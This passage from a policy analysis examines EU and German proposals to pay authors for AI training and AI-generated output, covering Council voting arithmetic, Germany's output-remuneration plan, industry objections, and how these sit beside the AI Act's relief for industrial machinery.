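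These choices matter more to a novelist than the principle. If lawmakers required a licence for training, she or her publisher could negotiate a price or refuse. If they created a statutory right to payment, an AI company could use the novel without her permission, and she would receive a share of the fees through a collecting society. A large publisher with a valuable catalogue would probably do better under licensing. A blogger with few readers, whom no AI company would approach for a licence, would be more likely to receive something under a statutory scheme.

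The Parliament's resolution favours a licensing market, while Germany's model is a payment for generated content. The other fourteen states can agree that authors deserve payment without accepting either model.

Transparency about training data is the most specific of the four demands, because lawmakers can build on the training summary under the AI Act. Weimer wants companies to disclose more than they do now, but lawmakers would still have to decide how much more. They could require companies to provide a list of websites or a searchable list of works, or to answer each author who asks whether a particular book was used.

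A complete list of works is realistic for books and commercial recordings, which have titles and known owners. It is much harder for billions of web pages, because a provider may know a page's address but not who wrote the text. Providers would also object that a detailed list reveals trade secrets to competitors. Giving individual authors a right to ask whether a company copied their work would avoid part of that problem, but it would help only those who already suspect copying.

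One way to improve enforcement is a bill named after Senator Laure Darcos, which was on the French National Assembly's agenda on 19 November. Under the bill, if there are signs that an AI provider used a work, a court would presume that it did unless the provider proves otherwise. This would help authors whose works leave no recognisable trace in a model's output, because the provider is the one that knows what it copied. It could be unfair to a small developer that trained on someone else's dataset and has poor records, so the bill's fairness would depend largely on how strong the signs had to be.

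However, a presumption would not help most European authors sue at home over training in the United States. An EU law could require providers to respect European copyright as a condition for offering their models in Europe, wherever they trained them. This rule would make the other demands far more effective against American companies, but it would also be the demand most likely to cause a dispute with the United States.

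The remaining demand is that AI companies keep lawful access to protected works. This could mean anything from retaining the current mining exception to making licences easier to buy, so it gives the Commission very little guidance. But it rules out the most restrictive policy, which would leave companies no practical way to train on protected European works.

It also conflicts to some extent with strong rights for authors, because access depends on consent as long as every author can refuse. Guaranteeing access would remove that veto, and payment would have to make up for it. Collective licences would ease the conflict, because a company could make one agreement with a collecting society instead of thousands with individual authors. They work well for music, where the societies already represent large repertoires, but most people who write on the web don't belong to one.

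The appeal's broad wording probably made it easier to sign, because governments that would disagree about a compulsory payment can all support "fair" remuneration. They will disagree when the Commission has to specify who pays whom, and the appeal gives little indication of which governments would still support a new law at that point.

### Whether fifteen states would be enough

Most laws need the support of at least fifteen states in the Council, and those states must together have at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. Schlinger and Hesse name six of the signatories, which together have about 59 per cent. Whether the group reaches 65 per cent therefore depends on the other nine, as the following estimates from current population figures show.

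| Possible group | States | Share of EU population |
|---|---:|---:|
| Sponsors of the May note | 8 | 38% |
| The six signatories named above | 6 | 59% |
| Those six and the nine smallest other states | 15 | 63% |
| Those six, the other five May sponsors and the four smallest remaining states | 15 | 66% |
| Those six, Italy and the eight smallest other states | 15 | 75% |

The fifteen states would probably reach a qualified majority, but perhaps only narrowly. If Italy signed, the group is well above the required 65 per cent of the EU's population. If it did not, losing the Netherlands could bring the group below that threshold. Fifteen is also the minimum number of states, so if even Malta or Luxembourg left, the group would be one state short unless another government joined.

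The supporters are in a stronger position to block a law they dislike. The eight sponsors of the May note alone represent more than the 35 per cent of the population needed to do so. These governments could probably stop a Commission proposal that gave AI companies wider exceptions without any payment.

Fifteen governments would have been enough for a formal request from the Council, and the Commission must give reasons if it refuses such a request. Instead, Germany presented the matter under "any other business", as Spain had done in May. This was quicker and spared the governments from negotiating a precise request, but it allows the Commission to respond in general terms.

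The fifteen signatures came from culture ministers, so they are good evidence of what those ministers want but weaker evidence of how their governments would vote on a finished text. The Council usually deals with copyright legislation in a different formation, made up of ministers responsible for the internal market and industry, who hear more from AI developers and companies that use AI. In Berlin, the justice, economics and digital ministries will all want a say. France, Poland and the Netherlands have to reconcile similar interests before they vote.

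### Authors' societies and their critics

Collecting societies welcomed the joint declaration. GESAC called it "a strong signal" and saw a growing recognition that authors need legislation to secure their rights and income. Schlinger reports that Tobias Holzmüller, the chief executive of GEMA, called the declaration a significant step and thanked Weimer for leading the effort. The societies would sell many of the new licences or distribute the payments, so they have a financial interest in the outcome, although their members would share it.

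Holzmüller also described the aim as legislation against the "theft" of protected content by AI. The word fits Suno's bypassing of a technical barrier better than the copying of freely accessible pages whose owners have not objected, which EU law may allow. If the fifteen governments want companies to pay for such copying, they are asking for a new right to remuneration, and it would be clearer to say so.

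Opponents of stricter rules had set out their positions before November. Google Germany's *Beibehaltung eines innovationsfreundlichen, ausgewogenen Ansatzes im Urheberrecht* (2026), an entry in the Bundestag's lobby register updated on 30 June, calls for keeping the present approach to copyright. Google considers clear rules on protected content crucial for AI. It argues that the 2019 directive made text and data mining possible while giving authors some control over the use of their works.

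That is a fair description of how the directive should work. But the control depends on opt-outs, and lawyers still dispute which forms of opt-out count. An author who never learns that her essay was in a training set also has little reason to object. Google's argument would be much more convincing if opt-outs had an agreed technical standard and rightholders could check whether companies had followed it. Both are possible without abolishing the exception.

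Researchers have a different complaint. Wyber (2026) wrote *Choose Europe… or Are Research & Science Better Supported by Copyright Laws* for Knowledge Rights 21, a group that campaigns for wider access to knowledge. He lists seven cases in which he thinks Europe fails researchers, and argues that if the EU wants to attract scientists from abroad, it should compare its copyright law with that of its competitors.

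His concern and the appeal's main demand are compatible in principle. Article 3 of the 2019 directive separately protects mining for scientific research, so lawmakers could make commercial AI companies pay without changing the rules for universities. Projects that combine research and commerce are more difficult. A university may train a model under the research exception and later want to release it to a start-up, or work with a company from the beginning. If new legislation narrowed Article 4 without addressing such cases, European researchers could lose industrial partners, while a company training in the United States might continue as before.

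European AI developers could have a similar problem. A small company in Berlin cannot easily move its training abroad or hire lawyers to negotiate hundreds of licences, but the largest American providers can. Weimer named fair competition as one of his conditions, along with transparency and strong copyright. A payment that started only above a certain turnover, or applied to every provider selling in Europe, would come closer to ensuring fair competition than a rule based on where the training took place.

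### The Commission's timetable for 2027

The Commission has given firmer dates for policy papers than for legislation. In April 2026 it told the Parliament that it would hold a public consultation in the summer, which Virkkunen confirmed in May. She also announced that a European AI strategy for the cultural and creative sectors would come in the first quarter of 2027. According to the eight governments' note, the Commission had planned this strategy in its Culture Compass for Europe of November 2025.

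Because a strategy cannot oblige AI companies to pay anyone, authors' groups will look for it to include a commitment to a legislative proposal, preferably with a date. In May, Virkkunen said only that she was willing to consider new measures.

Members of the Parliament are trying to influence the strategy before it appears. Schlinger (2026) reports in *Europaparlament will KI-Strategie der EU auf menschliche Kreativität ausrichten* that on 1 December they adopted a recommendation to the Commission with 21 votes and three abstentions. The small count shows that a committee voted, not the full Parliament. Hélder Sousa Silva, a Portuguese Christian Democrat, wants the strategy to put human creativity first. His political group, the EPP, held out in the spring for exempting industrial products from the AI Act. It supports the recommendation in *Europe must put human creativity at the heart of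 its AI ambitions* (EPP Group, 2026), and wants Europe to use AI's potential while making sure that artists can still earn a living.

If the Commission decides to legislate, it will normally first publish an assessment of the options and their costs. A proposal before the middle of 2027 is therefore unlikely, even if work has already begun. Greece, which sponsored the May note, will chair the Council in the second half of that year and could give the subject priority. The Parliament and the Council would then have less than two years to agree before the European elections in June 2029.

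A narrow law could pass in that time. The AI omnibus took less than a year, but it mostly delayed or reduced duties, faced an approaching deadline, and had the support of most companies it affected. A law that made AI providers pay would have powerful opponents and no comparable deadline. The Commission could shorten the process by choosing a directly binding regulation instead of another directive. It could also deal first with transparency, where the governments agree most, and leave payment for later. Authors would then find out sooner which companies had used their works, but would wait longer to be paid.

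## The German proposal that AI providers pay for generated content

In November 2026 the German government proposed that AI providers pay for generating content that competes with human work. Collecting societies would pass the money on only to authors and other rightholders who let AI companies train on their works free of charge. Under this output remuneration, authors would not have to prove which works a company copied. The reported terms include no rate and don't make clear whether code counts, so the cost to AI companies is still unknown.

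The plan is part of the government's reply to the Commission's consultation on EU copyright law. The German news agency dpa obtained the reply and reported on it on 27 November, in a story carried by Der Aktionär as *Bundesregierung will KI-Anbieter zur Kasse bitten* (2026). *Bundesregierung will Vergütung für KI-Output* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the government had not published the reply by the next day. The plan's details therefore come from press reports, and the full text may settle some of the open questions. The Commission's work programme schedules a legislative package that also concerns copyright for the second quarter of 2027, but the Commission has not said whether it will include the German model.

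### Why Berlin wants to charge for output

Justice minister Stefanie Hubig had outlined the idea at a copyright conference on 9 November. She had been more cautious a year earlier. According to a press release from the Authors' Rights Initiative (Initiative Urheberrecht, 2025), she hoped for clear court rulings and said Germany would have to discuss new legislation if the licensing market did not pick up noticeably.

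In her 2026 speech, which Cornelißen quotes, she said payment should depend on where AI generates content, "regardless of whether works are recognisable in the output". She argued that EU law applies to content generated in the EU, wherever the provider trained the model, whereas the Munich court had applied American law to Suno's training in the United States.

Output remuneration would also move payment to the point where rightholders lose work. De la Durantaye, a law professor in Berlin, explained in February 2026 that the acts copyright law covers mostly happen during training, which doesn't directly threaten rightholders' business. AI can replace their work once people use it, but at that stage there is often no act that copyright law covers. For example, a composer loses a commission when an advertising agency generates a jingle, but today only the earlier copying of her songs, which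 took no work from her, gives her a possible claim.

### Who would pay and who would share the money

A provider would have to pay when its system generates content that competes with works made by people, according to dpa and tagesschau's *Bundesregierung will KI-Anbieter zur Kasse bitten* (2026). Schwarzkopp's *Bundesregierung will Suno & Co für generierte Musik zur Kasse bitten* (2026) lists Suno, Udio and Google's Lyria among the music services that would have to pay. The person who types the prompt would owe nothing.

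The provider would pay a collecting society, which would deduct its administrative costs and distribute the rest. Nobody can trace a generated song back to the thousands of songs that shaped it, so a flat payment through a society is probably the only practical method. Germany already has a similar system for private copying, where makers of devices and storage media pay a flat sum because nobody can track what people copy at home.

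The restriction to works that are free for training makes sense because, under the existing mining exception, rightholders who don't opt out get nothing. The new payment would go to them. Those who opt out can sell licences and would continue to negotiate for themselves, as Warner Music did with Suno and Universal Music with Udio.

The payment would also give some rightholders a reason not to opt out, which Staats of VG Wort finds missing from the present exception.

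According to the reports, rightholders must make their works available for training free of charge. This could mean that they have to actively release them, or only that they must not opt out. If not opting out is enough, a blogger who has never heard of opt-outs automatically qualifies for payment, although a collecting society still has to find and pay her. If she has to register first, she will probably receive nothing while companies keep using her texts.

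GEMA has opted out for its entire repertoire, so on the reported terms the composers it represents would get no share of the payments for generated music. They would qualify only if GEMA withdrew the opt-out or let individual members leave it. Either step would be a sacrifice, since, as Staats notes, GEMA already offers AI licences.

Lawmakers would also have to decide whether an author gets a share if she opts out after a company has trained on her books. The model would still have been trained on them, although she no longer allows such use. It would be fairer to base her share on whether she had opted out at the time of training. If a company ignored an author's opt-out, she would get no share either way and would still have to sue.

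### An example with invented figures

Suppose a company sells an AI music generator in the EU. Every figure in this example, including the rate, is invented.

| Step | Invented amount |
|---|---:|
| Provider's yearly EU revenue from generated music | €200 million |
| Payment at a rate of 5 per cent | €10 million |
| Society's deduction of 10 per cent | €1 million |
| Money left for rightholders | €9 million |
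| Equal share for each of 60,000 rightholders | €150 |

One rightholder's share is the revenue times the rate, minus the society's deduction, divided by the number of recipients. At a rate of 1 per cent, she would receive €30 a year from this provider, and at 10 per cent, €300. Other providers would also pay, so her total could be higher.

Suppose that she could earn €2,000 a year by licensing her songs to an AI company. If she opts out, she loses the €150, so opting out pays on average only if her chance of getting a licence is better than 7.5 per cent. A composer with several hits should therefore opt out, while one with a few hundred listeners should stay in because an AI company is unlikely to want a licence for her songs.

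Her decision also depends on what others do. If half of the 60,000 rightholders opted out and the rate stayed the same, each remaining one would receive €300. This would discourage further opt-outs, which helps if the government wants AI companies to have plenty of material. But if almost everyone left, the result would be absurd, since the last 600 rightholders would each get €15,000 a year for songs the provider could easily do without. Lawmakers could avoid this by lowering the rate as works leave the pool, but then opt-outs would no longer make staying more attractive.

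Equal shares are also unrealistic. They would give a famous songwriter and a hobbyist the same amount. If societies paid per song instead, people could register hundreds of trivial songs. A society would need some measure of a work's value, such as how often people play it. That measure would favour well-known composers, who are also the most likely to opt out.

### Proof of compliance, easier opt-outs and the press

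The government also wants companies that offer AI models in the EU to show that they comply with EU copyright law, wherever they trained the models. This would go beyond the copyright policy and training summary that the AI Act requires, because companies would need evidence that they had followed the rules.

Much depends on what counts as evidence. A signed declaration would add little to the existing policy. Proof for every work is probably impossible. Bitkom's *Update on AI & Copyright?* (2026) points out, when arguing against related proposals, that rightholders don't have to register copyright in the EU and that no complete index of online content exists. An audit of how a company's crawler handled opt-outs would be more realistic.

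A provider that had trained in the United States on European works whose owners had opted out could not show that it had followed the European opt-out rules, even with perfect records. American courts might call the copying fair use, but the provider would still have to buy licences, train a new model or leave the EU market. For some companies, the duty to show compliance could cost far more than the output payment.

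It is also unclear how the government would enforce its plans against the Chinese providers now entering the market. A justice ministry spokesman did not say, and referred to upcoming consultations at EU level, according to Unternehmen-Heute's *Urheberrecht*. Authorities can put pressure on a provider that has offices and paying customers in Europe. They have much less leverage over a developer abroad that publishes a model for anyone to download, because the developer may have no European revenue to charge.

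The submission would also make it easier for rightholders to opt out and to check whether companies had complied. Bitkom prefers the robots.txt file and cites a 2024 study that found it on almost 84 per cent of the websites measured. The association admits that the standard, which dates from 1994, only lets websites allow or forbid access. The file is also of little use to songwriters, who cannot edit it on every site that shows their lyrics.

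The payment model makes this technical question more important because a collecting society can pay the right people only if it knows who has opted out, and it cannot learn that from a file on somebody else's website. A central register is the obvious solution, but Bitkom opposes one because it expects high costs, outdated entries and conflicts with robots.txt, and because a missing entry would not prove that a developer may use the work. These objections are fair for a register that guides AI companies, but weaker for one that societies use to distribute money, since authors could confirm their status when they claim their share.

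When an AI service looks up and summarises current articles, readers may not visit the newspaper's own site, which then loses advertising and subscription income. On this issue, the government has asked the EU only to examine whether copyright law has gaps and whether publishers can enforce the press publishers' right, which the 2019 directive created as a separate right over the online use of their publications.

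Output remuneration would not fit this problem well. It rewards rightholders for works they leave free for training, but a news summary may draw on an article published that morning, long after the provider trained the model. In addition, copyright protects an article's wording but not its facts, so a summary in new words may not infringe copyright.

### Other models for paying authors

The German proposal shares its central idea with one Staats presented a year earlier. Staats (2025) argued in *KI Regelungsansätze*, the slides for a talk on 10 November 2025, that authors should be paid for AI output even if it has no recognisable relation to their works.

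The written version of Staats's proposal has three parts. Authors would get a new exclusive right over the use of content that AI has generated with the help of their works. The law would immediately permit that use, as long as the content is sufficiently different from any particular work and the AI company had permission to train. In return, authors would receive a flat payment that only a collecting society could claim. To qualify, a work would only need to be of a kind that companies typically use for training.

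The government's version is less generous to authors. Staats wants authors to receive the output payment in addition to licence fees from AI companies for training, whereas the government offers that payment only to authors who give up licence fees. The two models also charge different companies. If an advertising agency generates a slogan with a chatbot, Staats would charge the agency, while the government would charge the chatbot's provider. Staats would exempt private users.

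Charging the provider is more practical, because a collecting society would deal with a limited number of AI companies rather than every agency, publisher and design office that uses their services. Staats's approach works better when a company runs a freely downloadable model on its own computers, because there may be no provider earning money from the output, but a business still uses it.

In its statement to a Bundestag hearing in February, GEMA (2026) also argued that the law must cover both training and output because AI content competes directly with human works. The proposal meets the demand on output. Cornelißen finds Hubig's wording close to what the collecting societies had suggested, but says nobody can show that the government took the idea from them. The societies would benefit from the proposal, since they would finance their administration from a potentially large new source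 of income.

The closest precedent for the rule on opt-outs may be a 2023 proposal by the copyright scholar Martin Senftleben. As Staats summarises it, authors could claim an output payment only if they had not reserved their rights, and the money would go to social and cultural purposes. Staats rejects this use of the money because the payment would come from the use of protected works and should therefore go to their owners. But a fund has a practical advantage. In the example above, €9 million could pay for substantial grants to musicians who lose work, whereas dividing it would give each recipient €150, which would make little difference to them.

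Senftleben has since developed the idea further as a "basic AI remuneration". *Wege zur KI-Grundvergütung für Kreative* (Senftleben, 2026) contrasts the current trend towards individual licences with the possible advantages of collective payment, and looks for ways to combine them. The German government's proposal is one such combination, with licences for those who opt out and a collective payment for everyone else.

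The Initiative Urheberrecht wanted authors to have more control. In June 2025 it proposed adding a right to payment to section 44b, the German copyright exception for text and data mining, and reversing the burden of proof (Initiative Urheberrecht, 2025). In its statement to the Bundestag in February 2026, it called for an opt-in, under which companies would need permission before training on a work. Payment for AI-generated content would only supplement the licences.

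The difference between opt-in and opt-out matters most for authors who do nothing. Under an opt-in, a company may not use their work. The government would keep the present opt-out rule, which allows the use, and add a payment. An opt-in respects the author's choice better, but it would leave AI companies without most of the web, because they cannot ask permission from millions of people who left no contact details.

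The Deutscher Kulturrat, the umbrella organisation of German cultural associations, was more tentative. In its *Call for Evidence* (2026), published in June, it puts licences first and asks the EU to examine whether an output payment is possible, mainly for content that no longer resembles the original works. The Kulturrat, Staats and the Initiative Urheberrecht all wanted output remuneration in addition to payment for training. The government adopted their idea, but as a substitute for licence fees.

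### What counts as competing content

The word "compete" could refer to the kind of content or to its effect on the market. Under the first reading, every generated song counts because people also write songs. Under the second, a collecting society would have to show that the song replaced one that somebody would otherwise have paid for. A track that a café plays instead of licensed music does that, but a song for a friend's birthday probably does not.

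Only the first reading is workable, because nobody can check what each user would have bought without AI. That reading would cover much content that costs no author any income, so lawmakers would need to account for this when they set the rate.

Text is the most difficult case because the same chatbot writes short stories, emails, meeting notes and washing machine instructions, and few authors make a living from writing emails. Cornelißen thinks an advertising text or an image would clearly count, but finds it completely unclear whether code or a list of test cases would.

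There are good arguments for and against including code. EU law protects computer programs by copyright, companies train on huge amounts of code, and the resulting models can replace a programmer's work. If the purpose is to share the gains with the people whose works made them possible, programmers have as good a claim as novelists. But most programmers earn their living from salaries rather than from selling copies, and Germany has no major collecting society for software that could distribute the money. Many open-source developers also publish code so that others can use it without charge.

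Whether code counts would greatly affect the total paid. If it does, software companies and the many manufacturers that use AI to write programs may pay more for AI. Otherwise, the payment would mainly affect services for text, images, music and video. Lawmakers should list the types of work that count, because a general reference to competition would leave the courts to settle years of disputes.

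### Setting the rate and passing on the cost

Staats suggests that societies set the price in the usual way, through agreements with associations of users or through tariffs the societies draw up themselves. He would like the law to set criteria, such as a percentage of the revenue earned from output. The government could use the same procedure but would apply the percentage to the provider's revenue.

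This is straightforward for a music generator, but for a general chatbot somebody has to estimate how much of the subscription price covers stories and images and how much covers translation, calculation or research. A provider that offers its AI free of charge, or builds it into a search engine, has no separate price to divide. Lawmakers could set a flat sum per user for such services, but that would charge the same for a person who writes one poem a year as for someone who produces advertising all day.

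A charge based on a percentage of revenue can also apply twice to the same content. Suppose a start-up sells a tool that writes advertisements and pays an American company for the language model behind it. Both could count as providers of generative AI. If both paid on their full revenue, the same advertisement would be charged twice, while a large company that made both the model and the tool would pay only once. To avoid this, the start-up would need to deduct what its supplier had already paid, as companies do with value added tax.

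Technology companies already distrust the way collecting societies set prices. Bitkom's entry in the Bundestag's lobby register, *Evaluierung & Reform des Verwertungsgesellschaftengesetz* (2026), calls for predictable tariffs, negotiations between equals, effective supervision and limits on security payments that tie up companies' money. Bitkom's members have an interest in lower tariffs, but the concern about negotiations is reasonable, because a society that benefits from a higher rate should not be able to set it alone.

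Users would probably bear much of the cost. Cornelißen expects providers to pass it on in their prices, and the private copying levy is a precedent. Another Bitkom entry in the Lobbyregister, *Reform des Vergütungssystems für gesetzlich erlaubte Vervielfältigungen nach §§ 54 ff. UrhG* (2026), says the levy began in the 1960s as a stopgap. Makers of tape recorders collected a flat charge from consumers and passed it on to collecting societies such as GEMA.

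At a hypothetical rate of 5 per cent, a provider would have to raise a €10 subscription to about €10.53 to keep the same revenue after the payment. Competition might force it to absorb some of the cost, but probably not much if all its competitors owe the same percentage. An author who uses AI for her own work would help fund the payment she receives.

AI providers could face another charge on the same revenue. In October, digital minister Karsten Wildberger called for a tax on AI revenue in Germany to pay for changes in the labour market, according to *Digitalminister will KI-Umsätze besteuern* (2026). The tax would go to the state rather than to rightholders, but providers and their customers would bear the combined cost.

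### The government's warning about base models

The government warns in the submission that new rules could make AI base models more expensive or less available. Because other companies build their products on these general-purpose models, higher prices can also raise costs for many businesses that don't use AI to generate songs or stories.

The output payment on its own is unlikely to drive providers out of Europe if the rate is moderate. A provider that owes 5 per cent of its EU revenue still keeps the other 95 per cent, and moving its training elsewhere would not reduce the payment. A provider that doesn't sell in Europe owes nothing. Free models are more vulnerable, because a developer that earns nothing from its model has no revenue from it to cover a flat charge.

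The duty to prove compliance is the greater risk to the availability of AI models in Europe. A company cannot easily remove individual works from a finished model, and training a new one is expensive. If the EU demanded proof covering all past training, some providers might delay or withhold their models. The EU could reduce this risk by applying the duty only to future models and accepting reasonable evidence about a provider's methods, but authors whose works were used to train existing models would then gain less.

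### The technology industry's objections

Technology associations had argued against such payments long before dpa reported on the submission. In its *Stellungnahme zum Fragenkatalog der Bund-Länder-Arbeitsgruppe „KI und Urheberrecht“* (2026), the internet industry association eco told a working group of the federal and state governments that existing EU copyright law was a balanced basis for enforcing rights and earning money from them.

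Bitkom, which represents more than 2,200 companies, takes a similar view. Its June submission to the Commission, *Call for Evidence on the Copyright DSM Directive* (2026), treats a reliable mining exception as essential digital infrastructure. In its July paper, Bitkom rejects both mandatory payments for lawful mining and levies modelled on those for private copying. It expects high administrative and litigation costs, little transparency about who gets the money, and harm to start-ups that cannot manage complex licensing.

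Several of these arguments are strong against a charge on training but weaker against one on output. Bitkom fears that companies would train outside the EU to avoid payment. A charge on content generated in the EU would give them no reason to do so, because it would apply wherever the model was trained. Bitkom also says that an obligation to license one class of works would lead developers to train on other material. Under the German model, a provider would gain little by avoiding those works, because it could train on them for free and would owe the payment for its output anyway.

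The association's concern about double payment is more serious. On the reported terms, a music company that trains only on licensed songs would still owe the output payment, because its generator produces music that competes with human work. The money would go to composers whose songs it never used, because it had already licensed the ones it did use. Charging this company as much as a competitor that licensed nothing would punish it for doing what authors' groups have asked for. Lawmakers could exempt output from fully licensed models, or deduct licence fees from the amount due.

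Bitkom also objects on principle that a broad payment would stretch copyright beyond its purpose, because copyright protects a particular expression and not the ideas or patterns that a machine extracts from many works. This is a good argument against treating the payment as compensation for copying, particularly when the copying was lawful. The government can instead justify the payment as a share in profits that would not exist without the authors' works. A justice ministry spokesman made a similar argument, referring to authors' appropriate share in the value that generative AI creates, according to Unternehmen-Heute.

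The dispute extends to the German coalition agreement, which calls for fair payment for works "necessarily used" in developing generative AI. Bitkom argues that this doesn't call for new payments, because only a huge collection of web pages as a whole was necessary, not any individual work in it. That argument favors a collective payment over a separate price for each text, but it is a poor reason to pay authors nothing as a group, since companies would still need the collection.

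## How the two positions fit together and where they conflict

Germany's two positions are legally compatible. The AI Act's high-risk duties protect people's safety, while copyright law governs who may use a work and who gets paid. The positions conflict in practice when a German manufacturer buys a general-purpose model, because the government wants the manufacturer to use more AI at lower cost but also wants to charge the model's supplier. The government does not appear to have explained publicly how it weighs these aims.

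### What the coalition partners agreed in 2025

Both policies go back to the coalition agreement that the CDU, CSU and SPD negotiated in spring 2025. In the version on the SPD's website (SPD, 2025), the passage on the AI Act is in a section on economic growth through data and AI, and the passage on copyright comes 18 pages later, between company law and the powers of criminal investigators.

The parties promised to work for lower burdens on business while the EU settled the AI Act's technical and legal details, and to apply the Act in Germany with little bureaucracy. They listed industrial AI, alongside cars and health, as a field where research should reach the market faster. They did not propose in their agreement to exempt machines or any other product from the Act, so Merz's promise in Hanover went further. However, the agreement also had a vaguer sentence about adapting European digital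 laws to a fast-moving field, which left room for his promise.

On copyright, the parties wanted a fair balance between creators, business and users. They said authors "must" receive appropriate payment for works that companies necessarily use in developing generative AI, and did not make that payment depend on allowing training. The government's November proposal departs from this too, because authors who opt out of training would get no share of the output payment.

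The parties also promised an EU legal framework "aus einem Guss" (cast in one piece), but they did not say what should happen when cheap AI for industry conflicts with payment for authors.

At the Digital Summit on 2 November 2026, Merz spoke of an epochal change that shifts power and resources on a huge scale, Leisegang reports. He said politicians must respond prudently and according to their values, but he spent most of the speech on the problems AI would solve. A week later, Hubig outlined a charge on generated content, which would redistribute some of the resources Merz had described. Merz could have presented the two policies as one coherent position, in which AI spreads through industry and the gains are then shared with the people whose work made it possible. Leisegang's main complaint about the summit is that it passed without a debate on how politicians should shape the change.

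The government comes closest to weighing the two aims in its submission to the Commission, where it warns that new rules could make base models more expensive or less available. The press reports on the submission don't mention how much of either effect it would accept.

Josef Drexl of the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition offers an argument that would connect the two aims. Drexl (2025) reasons that generative AI needs human creativity as an input and that AI output cannot replace it, so anyone who wants to promote AI must also promote human creativity. Paying authors then becomes part of AI policy. The argument works quite well for chatbots and music generators, whose developers need new human work. It hardly applies to a factory camera, which learns from pictures of people standing near a press. It also doesn't settle how much authors should be paid, since many people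 would keep writing without payment from AI companies.

### Safety law and copyright law

A government can want fewer safety checks on industrial presses and more money for songwriters without contradicting itself, because these policies address different problems. They also rarely apply to the same AI systems. The May deal changed nothing for the music generator Suno, for example, and an output payment would not affect a camera that stops a press to protect a worker's hand.

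The two bodies of law meet in the AI Act's copyright duties for general-purpose models. In the Deutscher Kulturrat's *Stellungnahme des Deutschen Kulturrates zum „Call for Evidence“ der EU-Kommission* (2026), the cultural associations say the Act's transparency rules are by no means sufficient for licensing. They want the law to presume that a provider used protected works unless the provider can show otherwise. The German government wants providers to prove that they comply with EU copyright law. The government is therefore trying to cut the documentation that manufacturers owe under the Act while asking model providers for more than the Act requires.

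Merz's case in Hanover was also only partly about product safety. According to heise online's *Hannover Messe*, he expected AI to bring efficiency, better use of resources and "above all" lower costs, which would make industrial production more competitive. A start-up that sells a music generator could make the same argument about copyright. The difference between the two laws explains why Germany can hold both positions, but not why it gives so much weight to the cost of safety paperwork and so little to the cost of a new payment.

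### Who gets relief and who would pay

Germany may hold both positions because the costs fall on different companies. Machine building is one of Germany's largest industries, and the April campaign was meant to help companies such as Siemens and Bosch. The music services that would owe the output payment, such as Suno, Udio and Google's Lyria, are American. Charging them would bring money to German authors and eliminate few jobs in Germany.

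Other German media policies follow the same pattern. In the coalition agreement, the parties said they would examine a levy on online platforms that use media content, with the proceeds going to the German media sector. In May 2026 the government approved Weimer's bill to make larger streaming services invest 8 per cent of their annual net revenue in European films and series. In *EU-Kommission legt Weimer Steine in den Weg*, Rudl (2026) describes Weimer's proposals as an attempt both to protect media diversity and to rein in American technology companies.

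In its response to the streaming bill, the Commission suggested that Germany cared more about strengthening its own production industry than about cultural diversity. EU law gives member states much more room to restrict foreign services to protect cultural diversity than to help the local economy. The Commission guards the single market and tends to look for economic motives, and the bill has nothing to do with AI. But if the Commission sees one of Weimer's cultural measures as industrial policy, it may well see the next one the same way.

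The nationality of the companies affected probably doesn't fully explain the two positions. The change to machinery law helps anyone who sells machines in the EU, including Japanese and Chinese robot makers. The reported terms of the output payment contain no exemption for European providers, so France's Mistral would presumably owe it too. Even the streaming bill covers German services, both private and public. American providers can also pass the cost of the output payment on to German customers.

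Who bears the cost probably still explains the politics best. The companies that gain from the machinery deal employ far more people in Germany than the AI providers that would pay. But this is an inference from the effects of the two policies, and the government itself has justified the payment as authors' fair share of the value that AI creates.

### Ministries and parties

A simpler explanation is that different people wrote the two policies. The coalition agreement gave AI, data policy and platforms to a new digital ministry under the CDU (Basic Thinking, 2025), while the SPD-led justice ministry is responsible for copyright. The parties' differences showed in April, when SPD lawmakers urged German members of the European Parliament to oppose the exemptions for industry.

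But all three parties signed the agreement that contains both policies, and Weimer, who led the copyright appeal, belongs to no party. Zimmermann and Schulz (2025), in *Wenig Gestaltungswillen und trotzdem grundsolide bei Rahmenbedingungen*, a comment published by the Deutscher Kulturrat, regretted that the coalition had created a ministry for digital affairs but once again none for culture. The lack of a culture ministry makes the appeal harder to dismiss as the project of one ministry, because Weimer's office is attached to the Chancellery, whereas a culture minister could have campaigned independently.

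The news agency dpa-AFX reported that the submission on output remuneration also came from the federal government as a whole, so the digital and economics ministries must at least have allowed it. They may have asked for the warning about base models in return, though that is a guess.

Some CDU politicians also actively support charging AI companies, as the Social Democrats do. Axel Voss of the CDU wrote the report behind the European Parliament's copyright resolution, and Karsten Wildberger, the CDU's digital minister, called in October for a tax on AI revenue. Wildberger had promised manufacturers relief from AI rules, but he was evidently willing to make AI more expensive.

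Nobody had to reconcile the two policies while drafting them, probably because different ministries were responsible for each, but that doesn't explain why the government as a whole was content with both.

### Independence from foreign technology companies

Merz has often complained about Europe's dependence on American technology. In September 2025 he said that Germany relied far too much on American software and called for European data centres, according to Reuters' *Germany's Merz says Europe still far too dependent on software from US* (2025). He added that the United States had changed fundamentally and no longer observed the rules. Two months later Germany and France held a summit on digital sovereignty in Berlin. The Federal Chancellery's *Starting signal for a more independent Europe* names investment in key technologies and stronger European solutions as the way to reduce dependence.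 The coalition parties also promised in their agreement to support EuroStack, an initiative for European digital infrastructure.

The lighter rules for machines fit this aim reasonably well. Europe has strong machine builders, and they have a better chance of keeping their lead if they can add AI to their products more easily.

The output payment fits the goal of independence less well. A packaging company that pays more for an American model still depends on that model. The money would go to authors and publishers, who don't build models or data centres, and foreign songwriters whose music is popular in Europe would probably also claim a share. A government that mainly wanted independence would spend the proceeds on European developers or exempt them from the payment, but the reported terms include neither measure.

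Other parts of German policy conflict with the goal of independence. Leisegang contrasts the 2025 summit, where Merz and Macron campaigned for independence from the United States and China, with the government's present reliance on American models. Looser data protection would also help the largest foreign providers. Independence is a real aim of this government, but it justifies the two policies better than it explains them. The payment might change who profits from American AI in Europe, but it would hardly reduce Europe's reliance on American suppliers.

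### A factory assistant under both policies

Suppose a German company makes packaging machines and sells an AI assistant with them. When an operator asks in plain language why the conveyor has stopped, the assistant reads the fault codes, explains the likely cause, writes a note for the next shift and drafts a few lines of control code. The assistant runs on a language model from an American provider that charges by use.

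This is fairly typical industrial AI. At the Hanover fair in April, exhibitors showed AI agents that organise production and systems that predict when a machine will need maintenance, according to *Der Kanzler und das KI-»Korsett«* (Edinger, 2026).

What the company gains from the May deal depends on what the assistant does.

| Task | Before the deal | After the deal |
|---|---|---|
| Explains faults, writes notes and drafts code | Usually not high-risk | No change |
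| Also stops the machine when someone comes too close | High-risk if machinery law requires an outside check | Still high-risk, but machinery law will contain the detailed requirements |
| Also rates the operators' performance | Generally high-risk as an employment system | Still under the AI Act, with a later start |

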